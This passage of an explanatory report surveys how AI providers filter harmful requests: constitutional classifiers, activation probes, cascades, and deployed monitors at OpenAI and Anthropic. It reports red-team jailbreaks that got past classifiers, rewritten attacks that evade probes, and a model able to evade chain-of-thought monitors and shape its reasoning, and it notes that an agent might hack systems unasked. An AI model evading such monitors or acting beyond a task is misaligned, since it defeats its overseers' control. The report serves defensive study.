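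Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real deployment. Participants learned quickly from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally investigate accounts that keep triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appear. Both points are fair, but the demonstration still showed that a universal jailbreak against such a system was possible, and finding one took a week of public effort. Nobody had found one against the prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate, but that result was a poor guide to whether one was possible.

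### When the rules change

A constitution is most useful when the policy changes. The provider edits the lists, has a model generate new examples and retrains the classifier, without having to collect and label conversations again. Sharma and colleagues did this when they narrowed the prototype's broad set of weapons to chemical weapons alone, and Anthropic did it when it rewrote its biology rules in August 2026. The same process can correct mistakes. In early experiments, the researchers found kinds of harmless request that a classifier kept blocking, added them to the harmless list and retrained, and false positives fell.

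Giving the rules to a general-purpose model in a prompt would be even faster, since a change of policy would require no retraining. The researchers tried three versions of this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of the three, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run, even though they were built from a smaller model.

A written policy is easier to inspect and argue about than a large set of labels. However, the classifier learns from examples written to follow the policy, not directly from its rules. If a rule is vague, the model that writes the examples may apply it inconsistently, and the classifier will learn the inconsistency. Testing is therefore needed to find out what the classifier does, because the policy shows only what the provider intended.

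### Two public designs from 2026

Anthropic hasn't released its classifiers for others to run. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, describes a downloadable classifier built on the same idea. The classifier reads only requests. Its constitution covers general moderation, with 29 policies on harmful content, ranging from fraud and self-harm to biological weapons and offensive cyber, and 17 on harmless content. The developers divided these policies into 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million training examples.

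The HaloGuard developers also wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory. Each counterpart keeps the subject and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose, for instance to legal analysis, history or journalism. A classifier that only reacted to the word "malware" would get one side of each pair wrong, so it has to learn something about what the user wants. Sharma and colleagues had found that harmless examples very close to forbidden ones made their data noisier. The HaloGuard developers may have avoided this by checking more, since their pipeline rejects or rewrites harmless examples that end up giving usable instructions.

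The smaller of the two HaloGuard models has 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On seven public benchmarks it had an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100, against 87.0 for the best rival, a model with 7 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful requests the classifier catches. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger HaloGuard model scored about 92, but the HaloGuard report gives two different figures for its false-positive rate, 3.5% and 4.7%.

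These results mostly concern general moderation, so they reveal little about how well HaloGuard would handle an expert's question about a virus. Some of its lead may also come from familiarity with the benchmarks. The developers modeled the style of their own examples on the training portions of several of the benchmarks, though they kept the test portions out. Two of HaloGuard's largest leads are on these benchmarks.

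The developers then reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's errors and decided that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Correcting these labels cut the small model's measured rate of missed harmful requests from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some corrections are hard to dispute, such as the one for a request for a joke about men, which a benchmark had labelled harmful. But the developers judged every case against their own constitution, so part of the improvement only reflects differences between their policy and those of the benchmarks. Nearly all the harmless requests that HaloGuard had wrongly blocked still counted as errors after the review.

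In an early design of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful training examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers now translate both harmful and harmless examples into 46 languages, but this has only partly solved the problem. In their multilingual evaluation, the small model still wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in the group of mostly European languages.

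Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) worked on a much smaller scale in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. Their classifier, BioSafe-Guard, is for requests to design toxic proteins. They used 600 requests to fine-tune a model already trained on biomedical papers. Half of the requests asked for a toxin and half for some other protein. BioSafe-Guard has no constitution, and each request's label depends on whether the protein behind it came from the toxin entries in a public database.

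The researchers divided the 600 requests into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The average F1 was 0.992 out of 1. They then trained a final version on all 600. In tests on new requests, it caught 624 of 631 requests for toxins and blocked 3 of 300 harmless ones.

These scores show that a small classifier can learn a narrow distinction from very little data. They are a weaker guide to how often it would block legitimate users. Three errors in 300 are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.9%. The main difficulty is that the researchers used the same process to write the toxin requests and the harmless ones, and every request asks for a protein design. The test therefore leaves out ordinary requests, such as a biology student's question about enzymes, and a much larger test of the same kind would leave them out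 too.

BioSafe-Guard learned from biomedical papers before it was trained on the 600 requests. Another model of the same size was trained on the same requests without that first step. It did almost as well on the protein requests, catching 97.5% of the toxins and blocking 0.7% of the harmless designs. But when it screened ordinary biology exam questions sent to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini's score fell from 94% to 55.5%. With BioSafe-Guard, the score fell only to 93.2%.

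Rewording the toxin requests also reduced BioSafe-Guard's detection rate, from 98.9% to 92% on one set of 50 requests and 80% on another. With a sample of 50, the true rate for requests like those in the second set could be between about 67% and 89%, which is still well below 98.9%.

In the main test, the classifier missed seven toxin requests, all involving proteins that researchers also study for ordinary purposes, such as developing new antibiotics or treatments for heart disease. It also blocked three harmless requests involving proteins that had medical or research uses but came from sources such as ticks and disease-causing bacteria. Quan and colleagues argue that any classifier that reads only the request will have trouble with such cases.

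## What does the classifier read: the request, the answer or the model's internal activity?

Sharma and colleagues built two classifiers in 2025, one that read only the request and one that read only the answer. An answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful when read with the request, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer in light of the request. It needed no special training method, because the researchers' usual input classifiers worked well on whole exchanges. It used about 50% more computing power than the old pair, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now had to read the answers as well as the requests.

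The researchers compared the designs with paid red-teamers, using much the same rules and grading as in the 2025 bounty programme. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about weapons. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took the attackers an average of 27 hours, by their own estimate. One of the 2 against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

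Two is a very small number, though, and a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if the designs were equally robust. The classifiers also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

Attacks that get past separate classifiers also tend to make the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The researchers are not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that does less damage to the answers.

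### Screening in two stages

Escalating only suspicious cases from a cheap classifier to a more accurate one, an arrangement called a cascade, brings the cost back down.

Suppose that running the accurate classifier on all traffic costs 1. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much and escalated about 10% of traffic:

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43

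The cheap classifier accounts for about 77% of this total, so further savings have to come mainly from there. If a nearly free classifier takes its place and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the cost becomes:

0 + (0.055 × 1) = 0.055

That is roughly eight times less than 0.43, and it is close to what the researchers measured when they made the change.

The savings from the first cascade were harder to separate from other improvements. It used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a newer accurate classifier and more efficient software had already reduced compute threefold. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the calculated 2.3.

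A cascade can't stop anything that its lightweight classifier fails to escalate. If the lightweight classifier escalated 95% of harmful exchanges and the accurate one stopped 95% of those, the system would stop about 90% overall. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the lightweight classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts on this cascade, almost exactly the rate for the exchange classifier alone. No attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore only modest evidence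 that none exists.

### A classifier made from one weighted sum

The classifier that adds almost no computation is an activation probe. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which produces new numbers, called activations. The model uses these to choose the next token and then normally discards them, but a probe copies them first.

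A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation (a) by a weight (w) and adds the results to a constant (b):

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Training consists of finding weights and a constant that give harmful exchanges a high total and harmless ones a low total. The total, called a logit, can be any number, so a function called a sigmoid converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

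A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. The probe calculates a new score at every token.

The guarded model has already interpreted the request, which a single weighted sum is far too simple to do. The model's activations tend to differ in a consistent way when the content is harmful. Anthropic compares these activations to gut intuitions, but the method requires only that the pattern occur with harmful content often enough to be useful.

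*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The 2026 paper uses Google's Gemma models to illustrate how little computation a probe needs. It lists 46 layers with 4,096 activations each for the 27-billion-parameter version. At one multiplication and one addition per activation, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

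### Training the probe on unfinished answers

Like the output classifiers of 2025, probes are trained on labels for complete exchanges but have to score unfinished answers. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by smoothing the logits and changing each token's weight in training.

The researchers smoothed the logits by averaging each token's logit with those of the 15 tokens before it. Suppose one harmless word produces a logit of 8 after 15 tokens at −2. By itself, the word would score above 0.999, but the average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.2. Harmful content should keep the logits high for longer than one word, so its average should stay high. In deployment, the researchers use a running average that gradually forgets older tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

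The other change concerns harmless beginnings. Imagine two answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would label the paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 for text that is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by its smoothed logit, written z̄:

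total error = sum over all tokens of (weight × error at that token)

weight of a token = e^(z̄/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all tokens)

This weighting is called a softmax. The setting τ controls how strongly it favours the highest logits, and the researchers used 1. Suppose that in the answer that becomes harmful, a token in the opening has a smoothed logit of −4 and a token in the harmful part has 3. The harmful token counts about 1,100 times as much (e⁷), so a low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the training loss. In the harmless answer, any token that reached 3 would have nearly all the weight and a large error. Training therefore penalises false alarms heavily, which is appropriate because one high score is enough to interrupt an answer.

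For probes, the softmax worked better than Sharma and colleagues' blend of current and highest scores, particularly in combination with smoothing.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a lower rate than with the low-compute classifier from the first cascade and almost as low as with the accurate one, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe read every layer, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it is better suited to escalating cases than to refusing them by itself. The test used recorded attacks, and an attacker who faced the probe directly could adapt to it.

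### Different mistakes

The probe and the text classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, but they don't make the same mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked jailbreak attempts by score, the rankings from the probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than those from two text classifiers. A likely reason is that a text classifier has to interpret the words itself, whereas the probe uses the guarded model's interpretation.

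Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier is therefore useful, because if one misses an attack, there is a fair chance that the other will score it high enough to compensate. Averaging their logits stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while averaging two text classifiers brought only a modest improvement. Anthropic also argues that attackers find internal activity much harder to manipulate than the model's output. This may be true, but tests on recorded attacks can't show whether it is.

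The final system runs the probe on every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. It then combines the two logits:

final logit = (0.55 × probe) + (0.45 × classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined result is −0.25, which corresponds to a score just below 0.5. The accurate classifier can therefore outweigh a positive result from the probe, but only if its own result is fairly far below zero.

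### Four designs compared

The paper compares all four designs on cost, robustness and refusals. It sets the cost of the separate classifiers at 100%.

| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
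| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. But a count of one is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, which would be worse than the measured rate for the separate classifiers. The contest had also changed, with four new questions, larger rewards and practice material for participants. Pooling the three designs that read whole exchanges makes the case for that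 approach stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large from the separate classifiers only about one time in 20.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, comparing it with the 0.38-point rise in refusals in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. The table shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the text-only cascade had a slightly lower rate than either. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, during which the system scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so only around one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

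### Very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design from Google DeepMind, in which probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the internal activity at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only for the user's side of the conversation. The results informed the probes Google has since deployed. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes offensive cyber as a harder domain than the weapons questions in Anthropic's paper.

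Programmers can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, often containing whole codebases. The activations for a large set of such prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training. Working around this made training 22 times as expensive, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on very long ones.

Whether a probe can detect a harmful passage in a long prompt depends largely on how it combines the scores of individual tokens. An average works on a short prompt, but 50 suspicious tokens among 900,000 hardly change it. Using only the highest score avoids this dilution but raises the risk of a false alarm, because any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless codebase could score high by chance. As a compromise, the probe built by Kramár and colleagues calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest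 of these averages.

| Method | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Highest scores only | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0% | 2.70% | 21.93% |
| Highest ten-token average (chosen probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
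| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of long attacks when it was trained only on short prompts. The chosen probe performed nearly as well as the version trained on long prompts, without the extra training on long prompts.

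The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants almost no ordinary requests flagged. A company that cared more about missed attacks might rank the methods differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro have the lowest overall errors in the paper's main results, although the paper says in places that its best probes outperform the language models. The probes' advantage is their cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower.

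Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe passes requests that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model decides only the cases in between. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the accurate classifier also checks the cases that the probe scores as most suspicious. One version of Google's cascade, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers warn that the margins of error overlap in most of these comparisons.

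Kramár and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, try about 2,500 probe designs. The best design had an overall error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the chosen probe's. AlphaEvolve also arrived at a form of the highest-score method. Searching for better designs helped but didn't remove the main weaknesses. When a language model rewrote attacks to make them look more natural, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. They conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

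### Dangerous words in harmless conversations

Taking the highest scores can also cause false alarms in short conversations, particularly for experts, whose ordinary questions are full of sensitive technical terms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that more harmless training data won't fully solve this, because Cunningham and colleagues had already used a good deal of it. The paper attributes the false alarms to the training objective, which lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the result.

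Their probe, which several Anthropic researchers helped to develop, keeps the 16-token averages but replaces the softmax. In training, it scores an exchange by the mean of its eight highest averages, so a verdict that the exchange is harmful needs support from several 16-token windows. This requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap and the eight highest can all contain the same word, but the averaging still dilutes a single spike.

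He and colleagues also penalise the probe for uneven scores, measured by how much the logits vary across the suspicious parts of an exchange. They apply this penalty only to harmless training examples, because a harmful conversation's scores can legitimately be uneven. It may contain a dangerous request early on and further details much later. In most of their tests, the probe performed worse when they penalised harmful examples too.

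The experiments used several open models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters. One test combined the 7,000 red-team exchanges from Cunningham and colleagues with 11,000 harmless chatbot conversations, and another used biology conversations, some of which broke the rules. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the new method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong existing probes. The gain looks much smaller on a general measure of accuracy, the chance that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random harmless one. That chance was already 97.40%, and the new method removed about 31% of the remaining error. Small differences close to 100% on this measure matter a great deal when a provider can tolerate very few false alarms.

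Most of the gain over Cunningham and colleagues' objective seems to come from averaging the eight windows. In the chemistry tests with Meta's Llama 3.1, averaging raised the score from 78.9% to 81.0% on a measure that emphasises low false-positive rates. The variance penalty added another 0.7 points, well within the variation between training runs. The choice of activations sometimes mattered more. Reading the output of particular components inside each layer, instead of the running total that passes between layers, improved the chemistry results by up to 12 points.

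The probe had about 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning a language model to do the same job on Llama added roughly 90 million. The probe roughly matched the fine-tuned classifier on biology and beat it on chemistry, but did clearly worse on a broader collection of high-stakes conversations.

The probe still performs worse in long professional conversations full of specialist vocabulary, where suspicious terms can keep appearing for legitimate reasons. Requiring consistent evidence doesn't separate a researcher from an attacker in these conversations. He and colleagues also didn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

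Another experiment showed that a probe can only use what the guarded model has recognised. When the researchers disguised requests in a form the model couldn't read, the probes did little better than chance. After they trained the model to read the disguised text, the same probe recovered almost all its accuracy without retraining. This limitation is partly offset because a model that can't read a request usually can't give a useful answer either.

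### Locating harm in an agent's work

Models increasingly work as agents, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. One session may contain hours of harmless programming and a single harmful command, so to intervene in time, a provider needs to know when the harm begins. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) present the Iris Cyber Probe for this purpose in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe monitors the company's Beam model.

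The probe reads 5,120 activations at one layer and condenses them into 64 features. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers that it carries from token to token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the session. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

It learned from about 52,000 conversations, divided into just over a million labelled chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The conversations came from real use of deployed models, outside suppliers and an automated red-teaming system. A language model labelled the chunks by answering a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy. If the answers left the label uncertain, the chunk stayed unlabelled and served only as context.

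Labelling chunks instead of whole conversations made probes much better at finding harmful requests. In matched experiments, the researchers trained the same kind of probe both ways and measured accuracy at low false-positive rates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored about 0.90 at finding harmful requests with chunk labels and about 0.64 with conversation labels. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at telling whether a conversation contained any harm, but it hadn't learned where the harm was.

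The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. In the test set, the probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the language model Kimi K3, working as a text classifier, caught 72.7%. This gap overstates the probe's advantage because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%), although the researchers found that many of its apparent false alarms seemed to contain harm. The two were nearly equal at identifying harmful conversations, at 94.1% and 92.6%.

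The probe also had the advantage of being trained on labels from the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. The comparison supports using a specialised probe for this task, but it doesn't show that the probe is inherently better at recognising cyberattacks than a large language model.

Timing matters more with agents, because a harmful command may take effect before anyone reads the answer. The probe raised its first alert before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of 2,828 conversations that contained harm, after that chunk in 28%, and not at all in 6%.

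Results also varied with the kind of data. At a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 92.1% of harmful conversations from the automated red-teaming system but only 72.7% of those from real deployments. On short, isolated requests from a public benchmark, the language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens.

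Detection was harder in longer sessions for both the probe and the language models. The probe outperformed the language models at every length, though only 29 test conversations were longer than 128,000 tokens.

Alfano and colleagues then replayed successful attacks on Beam that a separate red-teaming agent had recorded. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the response were counted as blocked. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, the probe still missed at least one successful attack. The red-teaming agent had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't measure how well the probe would detect attacks by someone trying to evade it.

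The probe is specific to Beam and to one cyber policy. The researchers say a version for biological weapons would need its own training data, policy and tests.

### Running a probe in service

A probe needs very little computation, but a provider still has to move activations out of a busy system, score them and perhaps wait for the result. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown with Beam running on four graphics processors and 64 simultaneous users, holding back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared one of the processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own fifth processor, output fell by only 0.6%, the figure given in the paper's summary. However, this setup used a quarter more hardware, so output per processor fell by about 20%. A large provider could probably spread the extra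 hardware over more traffic.

Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment method, which runs after the response, saves computation in a similar way. The guarded model already has the conversation in memory, so the assessment requires only a short instruction and a few more tokens. The method should also improve as models do, whereas a probe like Alfano and colleagues' is tied to the model whose activations it reads.

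A probe can monitor a response without being able to interrupt it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that can run probes inline or asynchronously. An inline probe works in step with the model and can end a response before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without slowing the response, but it may detect harm only after the user has seen it. Operators who choose inline probes can also set a time limit and decide what happens if the probe misses the limit. Letting the response continue keeps the service running but leaves that part of the answer unchecked. Stopping the response avoids this, but a slow or broken probe then blocks legitimate users.

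## How do the major providers run these filters today?

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a separate monitor to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The monitor was also a reasoning model, trained to apply OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI's own rules didn't require this precaution, since its system card places both o3 and o4-mini below the High threshold in biology and in cybersecurity.

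Hacking was a smaller concern at the time. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested o3, concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. On average, o3 succeeded at 29% of the firm's challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws and 29% of its simulated network attacks. The firm, now called Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and OpenAI reports a score of 100% on both. The firm had changed its challenges by then, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is hard to doubt. OpenAI's monitors now cover cyberattacks as well as biology and chemistry.

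### OpenAI checks the topic first

Astra's main monitor, the topic check followed by the safety reasoner, scans every conversation. The topic check should send questions about both baker's yeast and anthrax to the reasoner, because both are biology.

OpenAI runs several classifiers at the first step. Some read Astra's activations, and others are updated versions of the ones it used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A message goes to the next step if any classifier flags it. If two classifiers each miss 5% of the relevant messages and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). The second classifier adds much less if they tend to miss the same messages. False alarms from every classifier also go to the next step, but at this stage they only use some computing power.

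The safety reasoner is stricter than Astra's refusal training and blocks some dual-use help that Astra would give. It can therefore block an answer even when the user hasn't tried a jailbreak. Because these restrictions are in the monitor, OpenAI can relax them for a verified laboratory or security team without training a different model.

### Pausing an answer

OpenAI first used paused streaming on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and kept it for Astra. Activation classifiers trigger the pause, and the system escalates the conversation to the safety reasoner.

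The pause gives a slower, more careful check time to finish. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a harmless user waits briefly instead of losing the answer. OpenAI can therefore set the activation classifiers to trigger on fairly weak evidence, although the system card doesn't give their thresholds or the length of a typical pause.

OpenAI applies the pause only to higher-risk uses, which the card doesn't list. The card's account of the safeguards publicly summarizes a longer internal report, and OpenAI withholds some of the rest because it could help attackers. This is reasonable for a security system, but it means outsiders can't tell from the card how much of Astra's traffic is subject to the pause.

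OpenAI trains and tunes a new set of activation classifiers for each model because internal patterns differ between models. Its safeguards can also differ within a model family. On 22 September, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra. It rated them High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra, and gave them the safeguards it had described for the GPT-5.6 models. A customer who switches from Astra to one of these cheaper models may therefore get a different set of filters.

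### Stricter settings for higher-risk accounts

Two people can send Astra the same request and get different results. OpenAI trained a second refusal boundary into the model for accounts it assesses as higher risk. In cybersecurity, this boundary excludes most of the dual-use help Astra normally gives. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for these users, which should make it easier to notice an attack split into innocent-looking pieces.

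Astra also has a stricter boundary for biology. With that boundary on, it scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe responses. With the ordinary boundary, it scored 0.970 on dual-use requests. The similarity is a little misleading because the stricter boundary covers a wider set of requests.

Stricter settings are milder than a ban, so they are useful when the evidence against someone is weak. But a penetration tester and a criminal can have very similar usage histories, and OpenAI acknowledges that account-level measures are imprecise. If OpenAI wrongly assessed a tester as higher risk, the tester would lose much of the help the job requires and might have to apply for trusted access to get it back.

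Accounts are even less informative when thousands of people use Astra through another company's app. OpenAI lets that company attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without restricting the app's other users.

### Cyberattacks that nobody requested

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also have to deal with harm that no user asked for. An agent that is good at hacking might break into a system because that is the quickest way to finish an ordinary task. A refusal classifier that screens requests could miss this, since the request was harmless.

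OpenAI therefore runs a separate misalignment monitor when Astra uses tools. The monitor reads the conversation, Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). If the monitor finds signs of something serious, such as a destructive change the user didn't request, it can pause or end the session. In some products, the user can review what Astra did and allow it to resume.

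This monitor runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. It is also more limited when programmers' own software sends Astra requests that aren't linked to the earlier steps of a task. The monitor still checks these requests and can alert the customer, but it can't reconstruct the whole session or pause it automatically.

Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers tell it to. Astra also has much more control over its chain of thought. Among chains of similar length, it followed instructions about their form or content in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according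 to OpenAI. The safety reasoner is less affected because it classifies the response itself.

### Anthropic sells one model under two names

Anthropic offers one model under two names: Fable, which has broad filters and is available to the general public, and Mythos, which has some of those filters removed and is available to approved organisations.

Anthropic released the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 to only a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because it didn't yet have safeguards strong enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 followed less than three months later. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger, so the case for releasing Fable depended heavily on the new classifiers.

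Anthropic can remove the filters for one domain and leave the others on. It removed the cyber filters for the first Mythos 5 customers, who were mostly defending software. It also planned a version for biologists that would keep the cyber filters but not the biology and chemistry ones.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the same arrangement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the more permissive safeguards on Mythos as the only difference between the two models. A lot therefore depends on Fable's filters, because someone who reliably gets past them has, in effect, obtained Mythos without Anthropic's approval.

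### Which model answers instead

Anthropic tells the user whenever an Opus model answers in Fable's place. Without the notice, the user could easily mistake the answer for Fable's and might conclude that Fable was bad at biology. An attacker can also learn from the notice that a classifier flagged the request, but would learn the same from an outright refusal. Anthropic can also set Fable to block flagged requests instead of handing them to an Opus model, and it did so in some of its own cyber tests.

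The filters Anthropic announced for Fable 5 also covered distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. It is concerned that someone could copy much of Fable's ability into another model and release it without comparable safeguards. Requests flagged for distillation also go to Opus.

Opus 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology requests, is cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A fallback only has to be weaker in the capability the filter is meant to protect, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 doesn't have Fable's level of biological capability. A student with a homework question may hardly notice the switch.

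Opus 5 has its own filters, which use an activation probe followed by a second model. If they flag a cyber request, the request falls back again, to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that flagged biology requests have no such fallback. This is probably because the biology filters on Opus cover a narrower set of requests, closer to actual weapons, which Anthropic doesn't want any of its models to answer.

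A capable user probably still gets a lot of help after falling back. In an exercise from the Fable 5.2 system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, and the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos saved about 13 days and Opus about 6.

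These estimates are rough, and Opus 5.5 may not be the model that receives Fable's flagged requests, but they suggest that moving down one tier could halve an expert's gain. That is a good tradeoff when most of the affected users are harmless. It is less reassuring against a skilled attacker with one difficult research problem, and such attackers were part of the reason for having broad biology filters.

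Anthropic also changed what it stores when it launched Fable 5, announcing that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic and requests made through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. The records should help Anthropic find attacks spread over many requests, and they also help it identify false positives.

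OpenAI runs its misalignment monitor in a way that preserves its agreements with some customers not to retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

### Google's published design

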